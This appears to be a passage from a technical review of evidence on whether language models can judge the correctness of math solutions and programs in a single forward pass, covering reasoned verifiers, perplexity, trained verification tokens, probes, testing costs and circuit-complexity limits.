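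Once a judge takes the word "each" into account, it needs only one short step to find this error. The conventional verifier has a single forward pass, like a one-token verdict, but a long chain of unwritten steps can't explain its mistake here. More likely, the solution looks like a correct one and nothing made the verifier compare "each" with the relevant line. A written check goes through the solution line by line and makes a separate comparison for every line.

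Other examples are less clear-cut. A MATH solution simplifies −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2, when the last term should be −13. The conventional verifier gave it 0.827. The reasoned verifier gave it 0.438, only just below one half, so it correctly rejected the solution. Another solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and reports 12% where the answer is 20%. The reasoned verifier correctly rejected it with a score of 0.25, even though the rationale that Zhang and colleagues print also marks a correct addition as wrong.

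### How much the reasoning added

The paper's best-known results come from using the reasoned verifier to choose among many sampled solutions. The share of problems solved rose from 5% to 45.3% on the word-list tasks, from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K and from 28% to 44.6% on MATH. The lower number in each pair appears to be the accuracy of a single attempt without any verifier, so these gains do not measure the difference between direct and reasoned verdicts.

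Zhang and colleagues present the direct verifier's results in charts and describe them in words. It did about as well as the conventional verifier or slightly better, and the reasoned verifier substantially improved on it. Since the direct and conventional verifiers were close, the conventional one can serve as a rough stand-in. The team gives exact figures for it on the mathematics subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, using verifiers trained only on school problems:

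| Subject | One attempt | Conventional verifier | Reasoned verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

In abstract algebra, selection with the reasoned verifier gained 15.6 points over a single attempt, while selection with the conventional verifier, which takes one pass per solution, gained 12.1. In high school mathematics, the gains were 23.9 and 22.6 points respectively. Reasoning contributed a larger share of the gain in the two harder subjects. The hypothesis would predict this if solutions in those subjects leave more unwritten, but four subjects are too few to establish a trend.

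The gap was much larger on the word-list tasks, where the reasoned verifier came close to a perfect one. The hypothesis does not predict this, because the longest chain of steps the judge must complete without writing is short. The judge can check whether "b" is the last letter of "Jacob" without checking the next word, and it can compare each pair of neighbouring words in a sorted list independently. Writing may have helped partly because models read text as tokens, which hide the letters inside a word, while the rationales spell each word out.

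The two verifiers also differ in more than whether they write out their reasoning. On the word lists, the reasoned verifier was trained on an error-free check of every letter or pair, while the direct verifier was trained on one word per solution, so some of the gap may come from richer training. The reasoned score is also an average over 32 samples. Averaging doesn't explain the whole gap, because on college mathematics even one rationale could beat the conventional verifier.

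The reasoned verifier needs fewer solutions than the conventional verifier but more computation to judge them. On MATH, it matched the conventional verifier's result with five solutions instead of 32, a 6.4-fold reduction. But judging those five solutions with 32 rationales each requires 160 written checks, while the conventional verifier needs only 32 forward passes.

Training mattered as well as reasoning. Zhang and colleagues report that their direct verifier outperformed a judge that took a majority vote over 32 written rationales but had not been trained for verification. For school mathematics, that judge was Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model than the Gemma verifiers. So a one-token verdict from a model trained for the task can be better than a reasoned verdict from a stronger model that was not.

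For newer models, the closest evidence comes from studies that use a one-token verdict as a baseline for another method, because the judges in *Reasoning Is Not Free* did not give such verdicts.

### A yes/no question and a second model's surprise

A second model can react to a solution without answering any question about it. As it reads, it assigns a probability to each next token, and low probabilities mean that the text surprises it. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, summarise this surprise as perplexity:

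perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | question, earlier tokens))

T is the number of tokens in the solution, and the probabilities come from the second model. If that model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If one of the ten is a wrong digit with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 2.19. In a 100-token solution, the same digit raises the perplexity only to 1.19, so a single error has less effect on the perplexity of a long solution.

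Gorbett and Jana compared a second model's perplexity on the first model's answer with its confidence in a yes/no verdict on whether that answer was correct. Both methods take one forward pass. Across eight pairs of models on GSM8K, the yes/no question had an average AUROC of 0.463, slightly worse than guessing, while perplexity had 0.663. They conclude that a model's explicit judgement is far less informative than its perplexity on the same answer.

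Their main comparison gives a different picture. It covers 15 pairs of models on GSM8K, including all eight from the smaller test:

| GSM8K comparison | Yes/no question | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller test, 8 pairs | 0.463 | 0.663 |
| Same 8 pairs in the main comparison | 0.625 | 0.666 |
| All 15 pairs in the main comparison | 0.603 | 0.623 |

The yes/no result for the same eight pairs rises from 0.463 to 0.625 while perplexity hardly moves, so the choice of pairs can't explain the difference. A reversed sign can't explain it either, since that would turn 0.463 into 0.537. The paper does not discuss the discrepancy. A change in the prompt or in which spellings of "Yes" counted could produce such a discrepancy, as Jayakumar and Thilak showed in their image-question audit. The 0.463 result is therefore weak evidence that models can't judge worked solutions in one token.

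The comparison also depends heavily on which model wrote the solutions. The smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, got 5% of GSM8K right. On its solutions, the yes/no question did better than perplexity with all four judges, scoring 0.745 against 0.530 with Qwen2.5-7B. Solutions from such a weak model are often nonsense, which a judge can recognize without checking a calculation. On the 11 pairs where another model wrote the solutions, perplexity did better, scoring 0.663 against 0.582.

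Perplexity may have the advantage on better solutions because the model checks each written result against the lines before it. When it reads "45 − 4 =", it predicts the result before it sees the solution's answer. A one-token verdict has to combine all these checks at the last position. This explanation also implies that the error in the duck solution would raise perplexity only slightly, since a good model should give the "× 3" in the first line a low probability, but everything after it follows. Perplexity also penalises correct solutions in unusual wording.

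The same study allows a comparison across tasks:

| Signal from the second model | MMLU | TriviaQA with a text | TriviaQA from memory | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Average entropy over the answer | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Agreement with its own answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

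The yes/no question did best on mathematics, which would contradict the hypothesis if the other three results were sound. But it was near chance on trivia, where Yeom and colleagues measured 0.822 using different models that judged their own answers. A prompt or readout that works poorly even on simple facts can't be used to compare facts with mathematics.

The last row supports the hypothesis better. The second model answers the question itself, and the score is whether its answer matches the first model's. Writing out a solution first helped a lot on GSM8K, the one task that required calculation. The AUROC there is 0.898, which is 0.275 above the best single-pass method. The advantage is 0.007 on MMLU, where the second model's answer is a single letter, and below 0.03 on the two versions of TriviaQA.

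Agreement differs from a reasoned verdict because the second model solves the problem afresh and may never look for the mistake in the first solution. The second model also has to be a good solver. In these 15 pairs it was always more accurate than the first model, and Qwen2.5-7B solved 90% of the problems. Gorbett and Jana also limited MMLU answers to five tokens, so their results can't show whether reasoning would have helped on MMLU too.

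### A trained token that reads the whole solution

A one-token verdict on a solution may be poor because the model lacks the information needed to judge it, or because the word "Yes" fails to express that information. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on which explanation is right. Its method keeps the single forward pass but replaces the yes/no question and the word "Yes" with components trained to judge.

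While a model processes text, every layer stores two vectors for each token, a key and a value. Later tokens use the keys to decide which earlier positions to draw on, and take information from the values there. The stored vectors are called the key-value cache. Zhuang and colleagues add a special token after the solution, which draws on this cache at every layer. For that token only, they switch on an adapter, a small set of trained weights added to the model's own:

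weights used = W + m × RS

W is one of the model's original weight matrices, and RS is the adapter, a product of two much smaller matrices. The switch m is 1 for the special token and 0 for every other token, so the model solves problems exactly as before. A small network then turns the special token's final state into a score between 0 and 1.

Training needs only the final answer's label, y, which is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The team can place the special token after any part of a solution, and the target score at token t of T is:

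target = 0.5 + (y − 0.5) × t/T

The target is 0.25 halfway through a wrong solution and 0 at the end. The labels do not identify the line with the mistake, so the adapter has to learn which features of the stored state correlate with failure.

The team tested the method on the 2024 and 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest. Each model wrote 128 solutions per problem. The system averaged the scores over the last 100 tokens of each solution, discarded the lower-scoring half, and let the rest vote on the answer with weights equal to their scores. For the untrained baseline, the same model answered "Is the answer correct?" and its "Yes" probability served as the weight. Zhuang and colleagues call this baseline GenRM, after the 2024 paper, but it had none of that paper's verifier training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

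| Model | Contest | Plain majority vote | Untrained "Yes" | One-Token Verification | Any of 128 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2024 | 75.4 | 79.1 | 83.3 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 66.5 | 66.7 | 69.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2024 | 44.2 | 44.4 | 46.6 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 28.4 | 32.7 | 33.9 | 57.0 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 2024 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 83.8 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 2025 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 49.6 | 68.8 |

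On average, the untrained "Yes" gained 1.5 points over the plain vote and the trained token gained 5.1. Both start from the same model's reading of the same solution, so the stored state seems to contain information about correctness that the untrained "Yes" doesn't use. For the 32-billion-parameter model on the 2024 contest, the trained token added four points to the vote and the untrained "Yes" added none.

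The experiment can't show how much of the information behind the gain was already in the model. The adapter changes the computation at the special token, so it may have learned to compute something new from the cache. A simpler probe, which trained only the final network on the last layer's state, did worse, so not all the information was there in a form a classifier could read. But the probe lacked both the adapter and the special token's access to the cache, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The trained score was also averaged over 100 positions, while the "Yes" came from one.

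AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and most of the differences between the two methods amount to one or two problems. Zhuang and colleagues repeated each test 64 times, but always on the same problems and with solutions from the same pool of 256 per problem, so the repetitions give little evidence of how the methods would compare on another year's contest. However, the trained token led in all six rows, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

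Even the trained score was often too unreliable to select a single solution. For Qwen3-4B, the highest-scoring of 128 solutions was correct on 73.4% of the 2024 problems and 53.9% of the 2025 problems, both below the plain majority vote. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring solution also did worse than the vote in 2024 (63.2% against 66.7%), but better in 2025 (47.1% against 41.8%). When the highest of 128 scores decides the answer, one overrated wrong solution is enough to cause an error, whereas in a weighted vote the other solutions can outweigh it.

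## Verdicts on programs

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. One program sorts the list and returns the second-to-last number. For [3, 9, 4] it correctly returns 4, but for [3, 9, 9] it returns 9 instead of 3. A judge can reject this program by reading it, because the task requires distinct numbers and the program doesn't remove duplicates.

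A second program does try to remove duplicates. Before sorting, it drops any number that equals the one just before it in the list. It handles [3, 9, 9] correctly, but it drops nothing from [9, 3, 9], because the nines are not next to each other, and wrongly returns 9. To reject this program, a judge has to think of such a list and work out what the program does with it.

Judging a program is also a broader task than checking a modular sum, because the claim "s = 2" is about one run, while a program has to be right for every permitted input. One failing input is enough to reject the program, but the judge has to find that input.

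### Two open models judging their own programs

The most detailed evidence on one-token verdicts for code comes from Campos and colleagues. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b each write ten programs per problem and judge their own programs, and they used test suites to label each program correct or incorrect. The problems include algorithmic contest problems from LiveCodeBench and practical tasks from BigCodeBench that call software libraries. The percentages below come from the first of three test sets, and the AUROC values are averages over all three.

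| Model | Benchmark | Programs correct | Programs accepted | Balanced accuracy | AUROC of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | LiveCodeBench | 55.3% | 58.3% | 74.4% | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-Coder | BigCodeBench | 40.2% | 71.7% | 58.3% | 0.648 |
| gpt-oss | LiveCodeBench | 80.4% | 44.6% | 62.8% | 0.723 |
| gpt-oss | BigCodeBench | 45.8% | 42.6% | 61.7% | 0.646 |

The team also tested both models on a subset of the contest problems in Python, C++ and Java. Balanced accuracy across all these sets ranged from 57.2% to 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

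The three percentages in each row determine how often the judge accepted correct and incorrect programs. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder accepted about 80% of the correct programs and 31% of the incorrect ones, so a "Yes" raised the chance that a program was correct from 55% to 76%. On BigCodeBench, it accepted 82% of the correct programs and 65% of the incorrect ones, so a "Yes" raised the chance only from 40% to 46%.

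gpt-oss was too strict on LiveCodeBench. It accepted only half of the correct programs, and 73% of the programs it rejected were in fact correct. A developer could accept more of them by lowering the threshold on the probability of "Yes", at the price of accepting more incorrect programs too.

### Why pooling flatters the judge

The AUROC of 0.815 is very weak evidence of whether Qwen3-Coder can tell a correct program from an incorrect one for the same problem. The first LiveCodeBench test set has 1,646 of its programs, which form about 670,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect program. Each of the 208 problems has at most ten programs and therefore at most 25 such pairs, so fewer than 1% of all pairs come from the same problem. Guessing on those pairs would barely lower a judge's AUROC.

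Campos and colleagues tested how well the problem alone predicts whether a model's program will be correct. They trained a probe on the model's hidden activations at the end of the problem statement, before it had written any code. For Qwen3-Coder, this probe had an AUROC of 0.891 pooled across problems, compared with 0.886 for a probe that read the activations after the model had seen the program. Among programs for the same problem, the AUROCs were 0.514 and 0.553, respectively.

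gpt-oss gave a different result. Its problem-only probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.851 for the probe that had access to the program, and within problems the second probe scored 0.772. The model's activations therefore did contain information about individual programs. But when the team applied the probe to a programming language that it had not been trained on, the within-problem figure fell to 0.609. After such a change of language, no method scored above 0.64 within problems for either model, so the trained methods had no real advantage over the untrained probability of "Yes".

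Qwen3-Coder judged programs for contest problems better than programs for library tasks, although contest programs would seem to need more tracing. Its ability to recognise hard problems may also explain this difference. Its probability of "Yes", averaged over a problem's programs, predicted whether at least half of them would pass with an AUROC of 0.877 on LiveCodeBench (contest problems) and 0.670 on BigCodeBench (library tasks). If the difficulty of contest problems varies more, or is easier to recognise, the pooled AUROC will be higher for them even if the judge traces neither kind of program. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis that verdicts get worse as the unwritten chain of steps gets longer.

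### Whether the program is right and whether the verdict is right

If a model gives "No" a probability of 0.9 for a program that fails its tests, its verdict is correct even though the program is not. A developer choosing which programs to test needs to predict whether each program is correct. To choose which verdicts to double-check, the developer needs to predict whether each verdict is correct.

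For the second target, Campos and colleagues compared the probability of the model's own answer with two kinds of probe. An ordinary probe uses all the activations in one layer. The other, which they call a value probe, uses only six numbers computed from those activations. To find them, the team took the activations from two judging runs, A and B, and replaced part of A's with the corresponding part of B's:

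new state of A = state of A + R Rᵀ (state of B − state of A)

R is a matrix with six columns that selects which part to replace. The team trained it so that the model, continuing run A from the new state, would give the verdict from run B. The six numbers are the coordinates of a state along the columns of R, so they come from the part of the activations that can change the verdict. This is the AUROC of each signal for predicting whether the verdict is correct:

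| Model | Signal | Same language | New language | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Probability of the answer | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 |
| gpt-oss | Probability of the answer | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.598 | 0.544 |
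| gpt-oss | Ordinary probe | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.478 | 0.476 |
| gpt-oss | Value probe | 0.713 | 0.646 | 0.599 | 0.605 |

The ordinary probe beat the output token by 0.12 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.23 for gpt-oss when tested on the programming language it was trained on. On a new language, its lead shrank to 0.03 and 0.13. When trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench, it did worse than the output token for both models and slightly worse than guessing.

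For Qwen3-Coder, the value probe beat the best simpler method by 0.042 in new languages (95% interval 0.021 to 0.063). This advantage did not come from using fewer numbers, since probes on six random directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61. For gpt-oss, no method was significantly ahead. In some of its layers, swapping the six numbers produced the intended verdict in 91% to 95% of cases, but a probe on those numbers did no better than one on random directions. The part of a model's activations that controls its answer therefore does not necessarily show whether the answer is right.

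The output token is better suited to predicting whether the program is correct. In a new language, the probability of "Yes" had a pooled AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.691 for gpt-oss, almost the same as in the language used to set its temperature. The ordinary probe scored higher, at 0.790 and 0.693, but neither difference was statistically significant. Unlike the output token, the probe also has to be trained on labelled programs.

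### Python, Java and SQL

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, tested P(True) on commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three versions of Gemini 2.5. The GPT-4o models do not reason before answering, but Gemini 2.5 models can, so their scores may not all come from strict one-token verdicts. The test covered 1,055 Python contest problems from LiveCodeBench, 386 basic programming tasks in Java and 270 database queries in SQL. Averaged over the five models, the AUROC values were:

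| Method | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.798 | 0.604 | 0.719 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.703 | 0.595 | 0.641 |
| Least certain token | 0.776 | 0.651 | 0.676 |
| Functional entropy | 0.851 | 0.674 | 0.756 |

The "least certain token" method needs no second pass. It measures how concentrated the model's probabilities were at each position as it wrote the program, and uses the value at the least certain position as the score. Bouchard and colleagues recommend it when sampling several programs takes too much compute, but P(True) beat it in 9 of the 15 combinations of model and language and tied in one. P(True) was less consistent, ranging from 0.529 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on Java to 0.830 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on Python. On SQL, it beat every other method for two of the five models.

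The team suggests that Java scores are low because Java programs contain more fixed boilerplate. But the Java tasks also came from a different benchmark, one of mostly basic problems, so they may have varied less in difficulty, leaving less variation for any method to detect. Each model wrote one program per problem, so these AUROC values come entirely from comparing programs for different problems.

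When Campos and colleagues used the same contest problems in all three languages, Qwen3-Coder's balanced accuracy was 73.8% for Python, 64.4% for Java and 63.8% for C++. gpt-oss did best on Java (65.4%) and worst on C++ (57.2%), so the effect of the programming language also depends on the model.

Functional entropy replaces the verdict with a test of agreement. The model writes ten more programs for the same problem, and a language model groups the eleven programs by whether they would behave alike on all valid inputs. The score is:

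score = 1 − H / log 11, where H = −Σ P(group) log P(group)

P(group) is the share of programs that fall in a group. If all eleven programs behave alike, the score is 1. If nine behave alike and the other two each do something different, the score is 0.75.

The programs must be compared by their behaviour. Grouping them with a model trained to compare the meaning of sentences put nearly all of them in one group, and the AUROC on Python fell to between 0.50 and 0.53, with one exception. Two programs can look alike and behave differently, so a judge can't rely on how a program looks either.

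### Predicting a program's output

If a judge can't predict what a program does with an input, it has to rely on visible mismatches or on recognising a familiar algorithm. Researchers test prediction separately by showing a model a program and an input and asking for the output.

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models predict the outputs of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, filtered to avoid difficult arithmetic. GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it answered directly and 81% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

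GPT-4 made one of its mistakes on a function that strips every trailing "a" from a string and then every trailing "e". Given "xxxxaaee", the function returns "xxxxaa", because the string ends in "e" and the first step therefore removes nothing. GPT-4 answered "xxxx", as if the function stripped each "e" first.

Newer models have nearly solved this benchmark when they reason before answering. *CWM* (2025) describes a model that Meta trained on records of programs running. The model predicted 94.0% of the outputs correctly after reasoning in words, using 1,164 tokens on average, and 88% after writing out the program's execution line by line, using 497. However, *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) argues that such simple functions make models look better at predicting outputs than they are.

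*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) used 371 longer programs, mostly contest solutions. Models predicted each program's output for two inputs, one that produced a short run and one that produced a long run. For the long run, they also predicted the values of several variables partway through a loop and just after the loop finished.

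In one example, a program reads a string of zeros and ones and updates its variables after each character. The short input has 5 characters and the long one has 1,002. The question about the middle of the loop is what values three of the variables have after 501 characters.

The percentages of correct predictions, for the three models that the team tested both ways, were:

| Model | Reasoning | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
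|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

This is strong evidence that current models need to write out their reasoning to trace programs. The figures without reasoning may still slightly overstate the accuracy of one-token verdicts, because "off" for GPT-5.6 Sol means the provider's "minimal" setting, and because an output of several tokens gives a model several forward passes. But deciding whether a program is right can be easier than producing its exact output.

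The evidence on the number of steps is less clear. In 2,397 comparisons between a shorter and a longer run of the same Python program, the model's prediction was correct only for the shorter run in 528 cases and only for the longer run in 147. But the longer runs also involved larger numbers and different branches of the program.

Chen and colleagues found that doubling the length of the run raised the odds of an error by only 5% (with an interval from a 1% decrease to an 11% increase), after adjusting for the model, the type of question and the amount of data the program held. The graded hypothesis predicts a clearer effect, at least without reasoning. But the analysis combined results with and without reasoning, and without reasoning the models got so few predictions right that longer runs could hardly make them worse. A model can also skip steps in a long run by finding a formula for the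 result.

### Written reasoning and graded scores

Written reasoning improved gpt-oss's verdicts much less than it improves output prediction. Campos and colleagues let the model reason at medium effort about 498 programs, and it used a median of 1,101 tokens per program. Its balanced accuracy rose from 62.4% to 67.8%, and the AUROC of "Yes" rose from 0.68 to 0.73.

If one-token verdicts on code failed mainly because the model can't write out intermediate results, a thousand tokens of reasoning should have produced more than this small gain. A likely reason for the remaining errors is that the judge also has to find an input on which the program fails, and careful reasoning about other inputs doesn't help. The result comes from one model at one level of effort, so a model that reasons better might gain more.

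A judge can also report more than a yes or a no. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of attempts at tasks from Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line. The judge scored each attempt on a 20-point scale, and the team averaged the points using the model's probabilities:

score = Σ p(grade) × value of grade

Suppose the judge uses a five-point scale and gives one attempt a probability of 0.9 for grade 5 and 0.1 for grade 4, and another attempt 0.6 and 0.4. The most likely grade is 5 for both, so a judge that reports only that grade scores them equally. The averages weighted by probability are 4.9 and 4.6, so the first attempt ranks higher.

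Raising the number of grades from 1 to 20 increased the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. The prompt asks the judge to analyse both attempts carefully before it scores them, so these are not one-token verdicts. The 77.5% appears to be an average over 16 evaluations per pair, since a single evaluation gave 74.7%.

Much of the benefit of averaging probabilities seems to come from breaking ties. With a single evaluation, a judge that reported only the most likely grade tied 26.7% of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues repeated the evaluation 100 times on a five-point scale for one pair of attempts to speed up a database query. This judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times, while the averaged score preferred the correct attempt 69 times and the incorrect one 31 times. Breaking the 88 ties by tossing a coin would have given about 56 correct choices, so the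 probabilities contained some information that the grades lost.

The method used 20 grades, repeated evaluations and separate scores for three criteria to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task. This raised the share of tasks solved from 83.1% to 86.5%, while a perfect judge would have reached 92.1%. The judge also had the agents' logs, which can contain test results, so part of its task was reading those results.

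### Running the program

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, tested how much a judge gains from running checks instead of only reading the log. Their system lists the task's requirements, proposes a check for each, runs the checks on the files the agent left, and ranks attempts by the results. On 36 Terminal-Bench tasks with both successful and failed attempts, it selected a successful attempt for 30. The log-reading method from Kwok and colleagues, using the same model but with scores written as text, did so for 24.

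The comparison may favour the system that runs checks. Sun and colleagues count a task as a success if any of the top-ranked attempts succeeds, and their system ranks attempts mainly by five possible verdicts, so ties at the top are more likely than with numerical scores. Running checks is also slow: an agent that used the system while working took about ten times as long, though it solved 73 of 87 tasks instead of 63.

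Running a program against tests shows only whether it works in the cases they cover. In one case, an agent wrote a fast function for finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix and the corresponding eigenvector. The function passed the official correctness tests, which used just one random matrix of each size. The checking system tried 4,083 arrays and found a two-by-two matrix, with entries ranging from below 1 to about 10²³, for which the function returned a wrong eigenvector. The official tests had therefore labelled a faulty function correct, and test-suite labels in other studies of code can be wrong in the same way.

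New tasks often come without tests, and a language model that writes them can get the expected outputs wrong. *DuET* (2026) predicts expected outputs by running model-written code and by having the model simulate pseudocode. With GPT-4 Turbo, it got 81.1% of them right on LiveCodeBench. If the errors were independent, a set of five tests would be entirely right only 35% of the time, and a correct program would fail the other 65% of sets. In practice the errors probably cluster on difficult problems, which would make more sets entirely right.

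A developer can also learn checks from labelled examples. In *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), language models write sets of one to six small Python functions that predict whether an output is correct, then repeatedly revise the functions after seeing their mistakes. On LiveCodeBench, the F1 score of the checks written by GPT-5.4 rose from 47.4 to 79.6, while the score of those written by Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 37.8.

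The team selected and scored the checks on the same labelled outputs, so these results are optimistic. The checks by GPT-5.4 also scored 78.7 on programs from a different model, which suggests that they did not depend on patterns specific to one model's programs, but the problems came from the same benchmark.

### When a cheap verdict saves testing

A one-token verdict can save money if it keeps a system from testing programs that would fail. Suppose a system writes programs for many problems and wants to find working ones at the lowest cost. Let g be the cost of writing a program, c the cost of a verdict and T the cost of testing. Let p be the share of programs that are correct, a the share of correct programs the judge accepts, and y the share of all programs it accepts. The cost of each working program found is then:

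testing every program: (g + T) / p

testing only accepted programs: (g + c + yT) / (p × a)

The verdict saves money if:

c < (a − y)T − (1 − a)g

The first term on the right is the benefit of testing fewer incorrect programs. The second is the cost of writing replacements for correct programs that the judge rejected. If testing costs 100, writing a program 20 and a verdict 1, the acceptance rates from Campos and colleagues give these costs per working program:

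| Judge | Benchmark | Test every program | Test only accepted programs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | LiveCodeBench | 217 | 179 | −18% |
| Qwen3-Coder | BigCodeBench | 299 | 283 | −5% |
| gpt-oss | LiveCodeBench | 149 | 164 | +10% |
| gpt-oss | BigCodeBench | 262 | 251 | −4% |

gpt-oss loses money on LiveCodeBench because most programs there are correct and it rejects half of them. Even Qwen3-Coder's verdicts on LiveCodeBench stop paying once writing a program costs more than about 1.1 times as much as testing it, and this would be true even if the verdicts were free. Tests that finish in a second are rarely worth avoiding. A verdict is more useful when testing requires a special environment or a person's time. If the judge reasoned first and its verdict cost 20 instead of 1, the savings in the other three rows would disappear too, unless the reasoning also made it more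 accurate.

When programs will be used anyway and there is only time to test some of them, it makes sense to test the ones the judge rejects, because they are more likely to be faulty. On LiveCodeBench, testing 100 randomly chosen programs by Qwen3-Coder would find about 45 faulty ones, while testing 100 that it had rejected would find about 74. On BigCodeBench, the numbers are 60 and 74. For gpt-oss on LiveCodeBench, they are 20 and 27.

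These savings depend on the system being able to skip problems. Much of the judge's accuracy comes from identifying problems the model tends to fail, so a system that tests only accepted programs will skip many of the hard ones. If every problem needs a working program, the system has to keep writing programs for the hard problems, and the verdict is much less useful for choosing which of those programs to test.

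## How much a model can compute before it answers

A model that writes nothing before its verdict has to trace a program inside one forward pass, if it traces the program at all. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources their solutions need, limits what one pass can do. The usual argument for expecting one-token verdicts to fail on computed correctness has four steps:

1. A one-token verdict comes from one forward pass through a fixed number of layers.
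2. If the network's values have limited precision, one pass can only solve problems in a class called TC0.
3. To judge the claimed result of an arbitrary program, a model has to solve a problem that most researchers believe lies outside TC0.
4. So no fixed model can judge every such result correctly without writing intermediate results.

The reasoning is sound, but it shows only that every model must fail on some outputs, which is weaker than the hypothesis. A model could still give correct verdicts on all the short programs that anyone asks it to check.

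### Circuits of constant depth

A Boolean circuit is made of gates, each of which takes some bits and outputs a single bit. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1. With k = 3, it outputs 1 for the inputs (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) and 0 for the inputs (1, 0, 0, 0, 1).

TC0 contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class includes adding a long list of numbers and multiplying two long numbers, so the theory does not rule out a correct one-token verdict on the product of two six-digit numbers.

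Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, stay within TC0 if their precision is logarithmic. Logarithmic precision means that the number of bits in each value grows only as fast as the number needed to index the tokens, which is 10 for a thousand tokens and 20 for a million.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how such proofs usually work. In each layer, attention gives every token a weighted average of values from other tokens, and then a small computation runs on each token separately. A constant-depth threshold circuit can do this for all tokens at once. Since the number of layers is fixed, connecting the circuits for all the layers still gives a constant-depth circuit.

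Real models round their values to a fixed number of bits, typically 16 or 32. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit for that case. A transformer with fixed precision can only solve problems in AC0, whose circuits have no threshold gates and can't decide whether most of the bits in a long input are 1.

### Problems that seem to need a long chain

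Suppose a = 1 and b = 0, and a program has four lines:

- p = a or b
- q = p and a
- r = not q
- t = r or b

The values are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the claim "t = 0" is correct. Finding the last value in such a list of any length is the circuit value problem. It is P-complete, which means it can be solved in polynomial time and a highly parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. If TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in P. Running an arbitrary program for a stated number of steps is also P-complete, and so is deciding whether a given grammar generates a given text.

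Nobody has proved that TC0 circuits can't solve these problems. Kolaitis and Sengupta list whether TC0 equals P as an open question, so the argument about verdicts depends on the widely held conjecture that the two differ.

Judging a bare result takes about as much depth as finding it, even though the judge only has to say yes or no. Here t is a single bit, so a correct verdict on "t = 0" gives its value. If a result had seven possible values, a circuit could find the right one by computing the verdicts on all seven in parallel.

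### How writing lifts the limit

Each token a model writes enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so a result reached only in the last layer can go through all the layers again. In a model with 60 layers, 100 written tokens allow a chain of up to 6,000 layers. For the four-line program, the model could write 1, 1, 0, 0, working out each value from the one before it.

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with fixed precision can compute anything a circuit with T gates can if it writes T tokens first. They also trained small transformers on modular addition, which is in TC0, and on three tasks that researchers believe to be inherently serial: combining permutations, squaring a number repeatedly while keeping only the remainder, and evaluating circuits. On the three serial tasks, models without a chain of thought needed very many layers or failed altogether, while models with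 one succeeded once the number of layers passed a low threshold.

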